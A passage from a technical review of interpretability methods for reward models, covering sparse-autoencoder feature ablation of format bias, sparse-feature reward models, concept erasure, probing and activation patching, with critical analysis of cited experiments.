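| AllenAI Base | 85.5% → 81.3% | 73.3% → 71.8% | 51.0% → 54.4% |
| AllenAI Instruct | 90.7% → 87.1% | 75.8% → 75.1% | 43.8% → 50.1% |
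| Tulu 3 | 91.9% → 86.4% | 73.8% → 73.6% | 33.9% → 44.2% |

On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy. Removing a format preference should have both effects, since the preference helps the model when the better answer is also better formatted. Normal accuracy fell in all six models, but only by 1.0 point on average, so the ten features seem to have little to do with correctness.

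The method also worked on a smaller reward model based on Gemma, where Hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8%. The evidence for a second bias, politeness, is weaker. Inserting phrases such as "glad to help" into the wrong answers to 200 maths and coding questions lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and ablating politeness features raised it to 66.0%, a gain of ten questions. Testing the edited model on the questions without the inserted phrases would show whether the ablation removed the politeness effect or changed accuracy generally.

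### How much of the preference do ten features carry?

The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy roughly measures how much formatting affects a model's scores. Ablating ten features reduced the average gap across the six models from 41.9 points to 29.5, a drop of about 30%. The drop ranged from 21% in AllenAI Instruct to 43% in URM. Some of the remaining gap may be unrelated to Markdown, because RM-Bench's styles also differ in how detailed the answers are.

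Removing more features removes more of the preference. As Sun and colleagues increased the number of features removed in Skywork from 5 to 50, Easy and Hard accuracy kept moving closer together. Normal accuracy stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%, and average accuracy peaked at about 72.1% with 30 features. This looks like the effect of removing a concept spread over dozens of features rather than a handful. Fifty features are a tiny fraction of 1.3 million, but they could span up to 50 directions.

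Which ten features one removes also matters a great deal. Sun and colleagues repeated the selection for Skywork with other sets of pairs:

| Pairs used to choose the features | Features shared with the default ten | Normal accuracy | Gap between Easy and Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no ablation) | – | 74.9% | 41.6 points |
| 50 synthetic | 3 | 70.3% | 32.7 |
| 100 synthetic | 6 | 75.1% | 39.3 |
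| 500 synthetic (default) | 10 | 74.1% | 27.4 |
| 1,000 synthetic | 9 | 74.0% | 30.1 |
| 500 from RM-Bench | 7 | 74.4% | 21.5 |

They consider the results stable from 100 pairs upwards, but the 100-pair set closed only 2.3 points of the gap, while the default set closed 14.2. The two sets share six features, so those six probably have little effect by themselves. Most of the default set's effect must come from its other four features, or from combinations that include them. The set chosen from RM-Bench shares seven features with the default and closed 20.1 points, although choosing features on the benchmark's own text gives it an advantage.

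Some of this instability arises because the score measures how features respond to Markdown, not how they affect the reward. Later layers may not use a feature even if it responds very consistently to bold text. The 2024 experiments avoided this problem because they ranked features by their estimated effect on the reward and then checked the estimates by ablation.

A transfer experiment supports the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues ablated, in the other five models, the ten features they had chosen for Skywork.

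| Reward model | Gap before ablation | After ablating its own ten features | After ablating Skywork's ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 40.3 points | 26.2 | 19.8 |
| URM | 30.2 | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| AllenAI Base | 34.5 | 26.9 | 20.1 |
| AllenAI Instruct | 46.9 | 37.0 | 23.9 |
| Tulu 3 | 58.0 | 42.2 | −8.1 |

Ablating Skywork's features closed more of the gap than ablating each model's own features did. In Tulu, it reversed the gap, with Easy accuracy falling from 91.9% to 54.2%, below the new Hard accuracy of 62.3%, so the edited model did slightly better when the wrong answer had more formatting. Tulu's Normal accuracy also fell, from 73.8% to 63.4%, which means the ablation damaged its judgement of content. Ablating the same ten features in Skywork lowered Normal accuracy by only 0.8 points. A feature that is nearly separate from correctness in one reward model can evidently be entangled with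 it in another, even when both models started from the same pretrained network.

Sun and colleagues take the transfer as evidence that format bias comes from representations shared across the architecture. The shared pretrained weights are a more likely source than the architecture. QRM and URM are also weak tests of transfer because both were built from Skywork reward models.

### Are format features confined to the first layers?

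Sun and colleagues conclude that format features sit mainly in layers 1 to 3, where most of the 100 highest-scoring candidates are. But they searched only layers 0 to 9 of 32, with good reason, because the SAEs reconstruct later layers of the reward models badly. The result therefore cannot rule out format features in the other 22 layers.

The score may also favour early layers. Dividing by the variance raises the scores of features with small activations, since halving every activation halves the mean difference but quarters the variance. Hidden states in Llama models tend to grow from layer to layer. If feature activations grow with them, later features would score lower even if they were just as sensitive to Markdown. Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 would not correct this, because Sun and colleagues rescaled all layers together.

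Even if the features that detect Markdown are all in layers 1 to 3, the preference for Markdown may not be. An early ablation can end the preference by removing information that later layers depend on, just as deleting the asterisks from the text would. Much of Skywork's gap between preferred and rejected responses appears only near the end of the network, so the model could well detect a heading in layer 2 and compute its effect on the reward in one of the last layers.

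The individual features fit this description. Two of them detect symbols. One in layer 0 is active on any double asterisk, whether it marks bold text or separates paragraphs, and one in layer 3 is active on the asterisks around bold phrases. A feature in layer 1 is less specific. It is active on headings, code blocks and installation instructions, so ablating it may remove some information about whether a text is about software.

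### Is format entangled with quality?

To show that SAEs are necessary, Sun and colleagues compared SteerRM with a simpler method. At each target layer, they computed the mean difference between the Markdown and plain hidden states and subtracted it from every hidden state. Average accuracy fell from roughly 70% to between 47.6% and 59.5%. They conclude that the difference mixes format with content quality, and that removing a bias requires first separating it into sparse features.

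The baseline is a poor test of this because it applies a fixed shift rather than a projection. It moves plain responses as far as Markdown ones, even though plain responses have no Markdown component to remove. SteerRM changes plain responses only through reconstruction error and any selected features that are active on them.

Repeating the subtraction at successive layers makes the problem worse. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so a difference that appears in layer 0 is mostly still there in layer 1. Suppose Markdown shifts the hidden state by one unit in layer 0 and later layers pass this on unchanged. Subtracting one unit at each of ten layers leaves Markdown responses at −9 and plain responses at −10, when the normal values are 1 and 0. Such extreme values could make a model's scores much less accurate even if it represented format and quality separately.

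The results for Skywork suggest an overshoot of this kind. After the subtraction, its accuracy was 20.8% on Easy, 54.0% on Normal and 81.5% on Hard. A model that was insensitive to format would score about the same on all three, but Skywork now strongly favours plain text. URM behaved almost identically. The other four models lost most of their ability to tell good answers from bad ones, which is consistent with either entanglement or general damage.

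Fein and colleagues' results also count against the claim that sparse features are necessary, since projecting out ordinary dense directions for other biases reduced the newer models' accuracy only slightly. A fair comparison would project out the Markdown direction at the same layers that SteerRM edits, and match the two methods on how much of the gap between Easy and Hard they close. If projection then reduced Normal accuracy more than SteerRM did, the sparse features would have separated something that the single direction mixes.

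### Reward models built on sparse features

Another way to ask how many features a reward needs is to build a reward model that can use only a few. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, did this with a design called SARM. They trained an SAE on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama model, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features would describe whole sentences. They then discarded all later layers and attached a linear head to the features:

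r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

In this design, ablating feature i lowers the reward by exactly wᵢzᵢ, because no later layer can compensate. The SAE keeps only the k largest activations, so the reward of any response is a sum of at most k terms. In the version based on a 3-billion-parameter model, k was 144 out of 49,152 features. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions with other values:

| Features active per response (k) | Overall score on RewardBench2 |
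|---|---|
| 48 | 61.99 |
| 96 | 62.18 |
| 144 | 62.52 |
| 196 | 62.43 |
| 240 | 62.89 |

Cutting k from 240 to 48 lowers the score by less than one point, so 48 numbers per response hold nearly all the information needed to compute this model's reward. But the 48 features can differ between responses, so the reward may still depend on thousands of features overall. Each version was also trained with its own k. Zhang and colleagues froze the SAE's encoder but trained the layers below it, which could adapt by putting the relevant information into fewer features. An ablation would instead take a model trained with 240 features and delete all but 48, which might lower the score much more.

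A reward model can use sparse features without losing accuracy. The larger SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that used the same preference data. Replacing the SARM's pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered its score to 68.4. The SAE's features therefore help, but a model can learn most of the task without them.

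Zhang and colleagues also took the single feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight in the head by a constant. Rewards for good answers to safety prompts rose, while rewards for other responses hardly changed. Because the reward is linear in the features, this result is almost guaranteed if the feature is active mainly on good safety answers. The result shows that the feature is fairly selective, but not that the model's preference for safe answers depends on it.

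In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged. For each of three tasks, they found the K features that were active more often in preferred responses and the K that were active more often in rejected ones. They computed the dot product of the hidden state with each feature's direction and trained a small network on the results. With Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell when K was below 128 and improved little or declined when K was above it. At K = 128, the network used 256 directions, which is about 7% of the hidden state's 3,584 dimensions.

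The number seems to say that preferences occupy a small set of special directions, but a comparison of different inputs to the small network suggests otherwise:

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the chosen features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Dot products with the chosen features' directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
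| The whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions come within 1.4 to 2.9 points of the chosen ones. If the information lay in a few special directions, random ones should mostly miss it, so it must be spread widely enough for almost any large sample of directions to pick it up. The SAE activations do worse than the dot products for the same features, so the sparse code loses some information about preferences. Ablating a feature by zeroing it can't remove a signal that the SAE left in the reconstruction error. These results show what one can read from a language model, but a finished reward model might depend on fewer directions.

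Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained SAEs on reward models' activations rather than reusing SAEs from the base model. They compared each feature's total activation in preferred and rejected responses from safety datasets. GPT-4o then rated the features that differed most for relevance to safety, and they kept 32 of 16,384. They used these features to choose training data. In one experiment, they swapped the labels of the preference pairs in which the features most favoured the safer answer, then trained a new reward model.

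Swapping 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1. Swapping 5% lowered it to 71.8, while the chat score stayed at about 90. Random swaps hardly affected the safety score. Swapping the pairs with the largest reward gaps reduced it to 77.7 at 5%, but also cut the chat score to 57.5. The 32 features therefore identify safety quite specifically. The new models learned from different data, so the experiment does not show how much the original reward model relied on those features, but ablating them in that model would.

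Comparing preferred with rejected responses, as SparseRM and SAFER do, can also select features for the wrong concept. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE on high-reward and low-reward solutions to reasoning problems. Some of the SAE's features clearly separated the two groups, but 99% of the high-reward solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier using only length, the boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section reached an AUC of 0.70. Features that seem to detect good reasoning may therefore mostly detect finished answers. The study was small and used single runs, but the problem is general. SteerRM's matched pairs are less prone to it because both versions have the same wording.

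### Splitting, absorption and missed cases

The strongest objections to counting features concern the SAE's dictionary, because its size can change the count. A small SAE might have one feature for Markdown, while a larger one trained on the same hidden states might have separate features for headings, bold text and lists. Researchers call this feature splitting. Ablating one feature would then remove the whole format preference with the small SAE but a third of it with the larger one, although the reward model is the same.

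In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a first SAE's dictionary. They found that features of large dictionaries often break down into features of smaller ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If features have parts, the number of features a concept needs depends partly on the dictionary.

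In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a maths feature that stays inactive on algebra because the dictionary also has an algebra feature. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose all Markdown shifts the hidden state by (1, 0), and bold text adds a further (0, 1). If each shift has its own feature, both features must have an activation of 1 on bold text, and the penalty is proportional to 2. If the bold feature instead points along (1, 1)/√2, it produces the same total shift alone with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is smaller.

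Ablating the Markdown feature then removes the format bonus from headings and lists, but not from bold text. This makes the preference look distributed, although it lies along a single direction, (1, 0), and projecting out that direction would remove it from all three. Sparse features can therefore also split a concept that a single direction captures.

Tian and colleagues measured a related problem they call low sensitivity. They gave a language model the texts that activate a feature most, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, most features scored well on this test. But of 1,347 features with a clear interpretation, 82 activated on at most half of their new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the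 originals, compared with 83% of real examples, so poor imitations can't explain the failures.

Only about 6% of the clear features were this unreliable, but Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and those that needed long contexts, which may be less reliable. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. If a hedging feature is active on 60% of hedged answers and fully explains the penalty there, ablating it still leaves 40% of the average penalty. Someone reading the feature's top examples would not notice the problem, since they all contain hedges.

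Feature ablation still has uses despite these problems, and Leask and colleagues say that SAEs may still be useful tools. One remedy is to look for features that do not depend on the choice of dictionary. In early work on small language models trained with RLHF, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues kept only features that appeared in two dictionaries of different sizes. This guards against features that arise by chance in training, but it may discard real distinctions that only the larger dictionary can represent.

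Counting directions instead of features also helps. If a Markdown direction has split into ten features with pairwise cosines of 0.9, a single direction accounts for 91% of their combined squared length, and the preference is localised. If the cosines are 0.14, the value for two repeated-text features in the 2024 experiments, the best single direction accounts for only 23%. Reporting this percentage alongside the number of ablated features would make results from different dictionaries easier to compare.

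Absorption and low sensitivity require a different check, because the ablated feature never activates on some examples of the concept. After ablating it, one can collect the pairs whose margins have hardly changed, look for other features that are active on them, and ablate those too. If the remaining preference then disappears, the first feature had missed part of the concept. If it persists after several rounds, the concept may be distributed, or the SAE may have left it in the reconstruction error, which ablating features cannot remove.

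## Do probing and patching agree with ablation?

A probe trained on the original hidden state may detect part of a concept that an SAE leaves in its reconstruction error. Probing also takes less compute than ablation because it does not require rerunning the network with an edit. Activation patching edits the network by replacing part of one response's computation with the matching part from another response, whereas ablation deletes it. In practice, probes often disagree with ablation, although one might expect all three methods to identify the same direction when a concept is localised. Patching along a direction and ablating it agree at the last layer, but only because both reduce to the same formula.

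### From reading a concept to erasing it

A successful probe for hedging shows only that some direction separates hedged from direct responses, and the reward head may ignore that direction.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned probing into an ablation test in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained probes for six grammatical properties in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and used INLP to remove each property from the last hidden state. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In their first experiment, the input included the words BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before removal was 94%.

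| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
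| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries well, but removing information about those boundaries did no harm. Probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the importance of a property, although six properties are too few to estimate a correlation reliably. The result for phrase boundaries depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, as in its training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

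The result for grammatical relations is less informative than it looks, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden state leaves very little information of any kind. Removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed only the intended property. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the layer that predicts words. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3%. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 73.8%, so removing them probably removed other useful information too.

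The same check would work for a reward model. One could erase length from the final hidden state, add the word count as an extra entry, and retrain the head. If the model's accuracy at judging correctness stayed low, the erasure must have removed more than length. A recovery in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the new head might use information about correctness that the old head ignored.

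### Exact erasure

INLP can remove far more than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023) presents a method that erases a concept exactly while changing the hidden states as little as possible. It rests on a theorem: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the mean hidden state is the same for every label. ("Beat" here means achieving a lower loss, for any convex loss function.)

For a concept with two labels, the method simplifies to

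h′ = h − [q·(h − μ) / (q·v)] v, with q = Σ⁻¹v

where v is the difference-of-means direction, μ is the mean hidden state and Σ is the covariance matrix. Like projection, this subtracts a multiple of v. But projection chooses the multiple by measuring h along v, while LEACE measures it along q, which gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot for other reasons.

In the earlier example, a concept shifts the hidden state by (2, 2), and other variation has a standard deviation of 1 along axis 1 and 2 along axis 2. Here q points along (4, 1). Projection and LEACE both remove the shift completely. If a response differs from the average by (0, 2) for an unrelated reason, projection turns this difference into (−1, 1), while LEACE turns it into (−0.4, 1.6), which is closer to the original. Averaged over all the unrelated variation, the squared change is 2.5 for projection and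 1.6 for LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods coincide when the data have a mean of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Hidden states rarely meet these conditions, so projection usually changes unrelated variation more than necessary.

A better eraser can change the conclusion about where a concept matters. *LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags, editing one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the tags, and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had only mild effects up to layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. Linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers, so an experimenter could place the concept in the early, middle or late layers, depending on the method.

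The size of an effect also depends on the erasure method. The researchers erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B. They fitted each layer's eraser to hidden states that had already passed through the earlier erasers, because each edit changes the hidden states in later layers. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. An older method that doesn't correct for correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, which would have overstated the increase by a factor of about two and a half.

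Exact erasure still cannot show that a concept is localised. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE, after rescaling the data to equal variance, removes at most one direction for any concept with two labels. Removing one direction would therefore be enough to erase hedging linearly in any reward model, because hedging has two labels.

As with projection, equal averages don't guarantee that the reward ignores the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still rank the two groups differently. Suppose three direct responses have rewards of 0, 0 and 3 after erasure, and every hedged response has a reward of 1. Both groups average 1, but a hedged response still beats a randomly chosen direct response two thirds of the time. Since developers use reward models to rank responses, the experimenter has to check the rankings as well as the averages.

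### Probing preferences in reward models

*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026; not the ArmoRM team) reports the largest set of probing results for reward models. Its benchmark, MRMBench, tests whether linear classifiers can read six properties from a reward model's final hidden state. Each property has its own classifier, trained on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses while the reward model is frozen. An easy version of the benchmark has two labels per property, such as "succinct" and "verbose", and a hard version has three.

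These are some of their results on the easy version, in per cent:

| Reward model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B baseline | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 82.2 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 70.9 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 81.2 |
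| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively, though none does well on every property. The results for harmlessness support this, since they differ a lot between models and reach 90.9%. The other columns are suspicious because five reward models in the full results scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and several had identical scores on verbosity or correctness. Probes that always guess the most common label would produce this pattern. If 90.9% of the test responses have the same complexity label, then GPM's probe, which scored 91.1%, learned almost nothing about complexity.

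Wang and colleagues merged labels to reduce such imbalances, but they don't report how common each label is in the test set. The hard version has a similar problem. RM-Mistral-7B and RM-Gemma-2B both scored 71.7% on helpfulness, 38.2% on complexity and about 21% on coherence, which is worse than guessing at random among three labels. Elazar and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting in their table the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

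Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, then used each to train a language model. For each property, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the language model's performance on that property. This makes probing useful for choosing a reward model, but more training data could improve both measures without the reward depending on the probe's direction.

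Their method for finding which properties the reward relies on has a more basic flaw. They group labelled responses into clusters for each property and measure how far a new response's hidden state lies from the cluster centres. They take a short distance to the harmlessness centres, as for a question about making a pipe bomb, to mean that the reward relies on harmlessness. However, the distance also depends on directions that the head ignores. In the toy model with w = (2, 1, 0), moving a response along axis 3 changes its distance from every centre but not its reward.

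When Wang and colleagues left out responses that were far from all the centres during reinforcement learning, the trained model won 62.5% of comparisons with the model before this training, compared with about 57% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they left out the same number of responses at random. Distance may thus identify unfamiliar responses whose rewards are less reliable. But testing whether the rewards rely on harmlessness would require removing harmlessness and measuring the change.

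### Swapping parts of two responses

Preference data suit activation patching well because they come in pairs. Let h₁ be the hidden state of the preferred response and h₂ that of the rejected one. The formula that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give for patching along a direction v becomes

h₁′ = h₁ + (v·h₂ − v·h₁)v

This changes the preferred response only along v, where it now has the rejected response's value. Researchers call this noising, and it tests whether the preferred response's original value is necessary to keep its reward high. Denoising instead copies the preferred response's value into the rejected response, to test whether that value is sufficient to raise the reward.

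At the last layer, noising lowers the preferred response's reward by

(v·(h₁ − h₂))(w·v)

and denoising raises the rejected response's reward by the same amount. Projecting v out of both responses also reduces the margin by this amount, as the earlier formula for margins shows. So there is no point in using patching to confirm a projection at the last layer, because the two tests cannot disagree there.

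They can in earlier layers. Suppose the preferred response has a value of 1 on both axes, a and b, of a middle layer, the rejected response has 0 on both, and later layers turn these values into a reward of at most one point.

| How later layers compute the reward | Loss from noising a | Gain from denoising a | Margin lost by projecting out a |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point if either a or b is above zero | 0 | 1 | 0 |
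| One point only if both are above zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half a point for each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, axis a appears irrelevant under both noising and projection, but denoising shows that it can produce the whole preference by itself. A large gain from denoising with no loss from noising therefore suggests redundant copies. The second row has the opposite pattern because neither axis is enough alone. An experiment that uses only noising or only denoising can't distinguish a redundant axis from an unused one, or a necessary axis from a sufficient one.

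### Learning the direction

So far v has come from a separate calculation, such as a difference of means. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns v. For each interchange intervention, another name for activation patching, DAS uses a prediction of what the output should be after the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts v until the outputs match the predictions.

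For hedging in a reward model, one could pair a direct, correct answer with a hedged, incorrect one. Swapping only the hedging should give the first answer the reward of a hedged, correct answer, which one can measure by writing and scoring such an answer. DAS would search for the direction v along which swapping brings the rewards closest to these targets over many pairs.

The pairs have to differ in more than one concept. If they differed only in hedging, copying the entire reward from one response to the other would meet the target perfectly. Patching along w at the last layer does this, so DAS could return w for hedging, length and correctness and seem to have localised all three.

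Varying two concepts at once makes the test useful. In the earlier model, length points along (1, 0), correctness points along (0.6, 0.8), and w = (1, 0.5), so each concept is worth one point. To swap length without affecting correctness, v must be at right angles to the correctness direction, which gives (0.8, −0.6). Patching a difference of one unit of length along this v moves the reward by

(0.8)(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4

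instead of the full point. A direction that transferred more of the length effect would also transfer some correctness. DAS would therefore miss its targets, and this failure would reveal that the two concepts are entangled along the directions that it can choose.

DAS optimises v for its effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that it may therefore succeed by finding a direction that the network does not normally use.

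### The subspace-patching illusion

Their simplest example is a network that turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes its output with the weights (0, 2, 1). The output is always x, and it comes entirely from axis 3. Axis 1 varies with x but has a weight of 0, so it is disconnected from the output. Axis 2 has a weight of 2 but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Suppose we patch from x = 3 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the diagonal between axes 1 and 2. The hidden states differ by (2, 0, 2), so patching adds (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1). The result is (2, 1, 1), which gives an output of 3. The patch seems to have transferred x, although the network does not ordinarily use the diagonal to compute its output. The two inputs differ along axis 1, and the patch uses that difference to activate the dormant axis 2.

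Ablation can mislead just as easily. The next table adds the effect of projecting each direction out of the hidden state for x = 1.

| Direction | Output after patching from x = 3 | Output after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 (disconnected) | 1 | 1 |
| Axis 2 (dormant) | 1 | 1 |
| Axis 3 (carries x) | 3 | 0 |
| Diagonal between axes 1 and 2 | 3 | 0 |

By either test, the diagonal is as good a location for x as axis 3. Testing the diagonal's two parts separately is the only way to see the difference, because neither part has any effect alone.

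Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences like one in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone. The sentence stops before the recipient's name, and the model correctly fills in "Mary". Earlier work had traced information about the order of the names to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which pass it to heads in later layers. The MLP in layer 8 contributed little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to find a direction for name order inside that MLP, and patched it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They measured how much the patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A value of 100% means the gap disappears on average.

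| What they patched | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% |
| A learned direction in the hidden state between layers | 140.7% |

One direction inside the MLP had a large effect, although patching the whole MLP slightly widened the gap. This mismatch is one warning sign, and a second is that the direction lost most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed its disconnected part. The direction in the hidden state between layers still produced a 127.5% reduction after the same removal, and they regard it as a genuine success for DAS.

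MLPs have room for many such illusions because they have more neurons than outputs. In each MLP of GPT-2 Small, 3,072 neurons write to a hidden state with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. In each MLP of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, on which many reward models are built, 14,336 neurons write to 4,096 entries, so at least 10,240 dimensions are disconnected. Experimenters who use DAS inside these MLPs should therefore retest the learned direction without its disconnected part and compare the direction's effect with that of the whole MLP.

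Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some force even in the small network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can rotate its hidden state so that the diagonal becomes the axis that carries x, and the old axis 3 becomes a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant axis. The verdict then depends on the choice of axes, as it does with reward bases.

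That rotation isn't available in GPT-2, because it would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the hidden state outside it. The architecture separates the MLP from the rest of the network, so the −8% result for the whole MLP is still hard to reconcile with a direction there that carries name order. Makelov and colleagues also consider the possibility that two directions in the MLP both carry the information and normally cancel out, but they find this implausible as a general explanation.

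For a reward model's final hidden state, Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger. The head's output depends only on the component along w, so every other direction affects it only through its overlap with w, and neither patching nor projection can show which of these directions the model "really" uses. Inside an MLP, Makelov and colleagues' checks are more informative.

### Attribution and patching in reward-lens

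Nadaf compared patching with attribution in Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Attribution here splits the difference in reward between two responses into direct contributions from each block. To patch, Nadaf replaced the output of one block at a time in the preferred response with the same block's output in the rejected response. Each method gives one number for each of the 32 attention blocks and 32 MLPs. If direct contributions predict the effects of patching, the two methods should rank these 64 blocks similarly.

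| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

These are rank correlations between the absolute sizes of the two effects. Nadaf concludes that linear attribution does not predict causal importance, and recommends in the library's documentation that researchers use attribution to explore and patching to check important claims.

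The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, because patching all 64 blocks takes about half an hour per pair. The p-values, as low as 0.0002, cover only the 64 blocks within that pair, so they don't indicate whether another pair would give the same result. The choice of statistic also matters, since for ArmoRM on correctness the ordinary correlation is 0.42 but the rank correlation is 0.125. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) hypothesises that reward models process rare kinds of preference through separate, distributed circuits. If so, the results for one pair could be especially unrepresentative.

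On the helpfulness pair, Skywork's last three MLPs had the largest direct contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but patching late MLPs had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs, at 30.31 and 11.53 points, and the first attention block, at 6.09. Nadaf attributes this disagreement to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths compensate when a late MLP is removed.

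Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP. Only the final normalisation and the head come after it, and neither can recompute what the patch removed. Parallel paths contribute the same amount to the sum whether or not the last MLP changes. Replacing the MLP's output at the last token should therefore remove roughly its direct contribution, which is the largest of all 64. Normalisation could change the size of this effect, as it did for the toy response, but is unlikely to cancel it almost completely.

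A better explanation is that the library copies a block's output only at the token positions that both responses have, and the two responses usually differ in length. If the rejected response is shorter, the library does not patch the last token of the preferred response, which the head uses to compute the reward. Patching the last MLP at the earlier tokens then has no effect on the reward, because no attention block follows to carry the change to the last token.

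The same detail would produce much of the overall pattern. A change in the first MLP at earlier tokens can reach the last token through 31 further attention blocks, while a change in the second-to-last MLP can reach it through only one. Patching effects would therefore tend to shrink with depth even in a model with no redundancy. If the rejected response is longer instead, the library does patch the last token, but with an output from the middle of the other response. In both cases, the library fails to swap the two final outputs that attribution compares.

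The very large effects in early layers are also doubtful evidence of where a preference is located. The first MLP mostly processes the word at each position, so swapping its output at every shared position partly replaces the words of one response with those of another, in places where they don't fit. The resulting drop of 30 points is several times the average margin and looks more like general damage than the removal of one preference.

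The library checks for such unnatural states by flagging any patched output whose distance from ordinary outputs, measured in standard deviations and corrected for correlations, exceeds 2. That threshold is far too low for outputs with 4,096 entries. If the outputs are normally distributed, even an ordinary output typically lies at a distance of about √4,096 = 64, so the check would flag nearly everything.

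Researchers could patch the last MLP's output only at the last token, using the other response's last token as the source. If the reward changed by about the direct contribution, the missing token would explain the original result. They could then patch earlier blocks in the same way, over many pairs, to see how much real redundancy is left. Until then, the negative correlations are weak evidence about how reward models distribute their computation.

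### Why the concept curves are straight

The library's other causal test adds each concept's direction to the hidden state at strengths from −2 to 2. As explained earlier, adding any vector just before the head changes the reward linearly, with a slope proportional to the vector's cosine with w. Skywork's results fit this closely for all six concepts, and ArmoRM's fit less closely.

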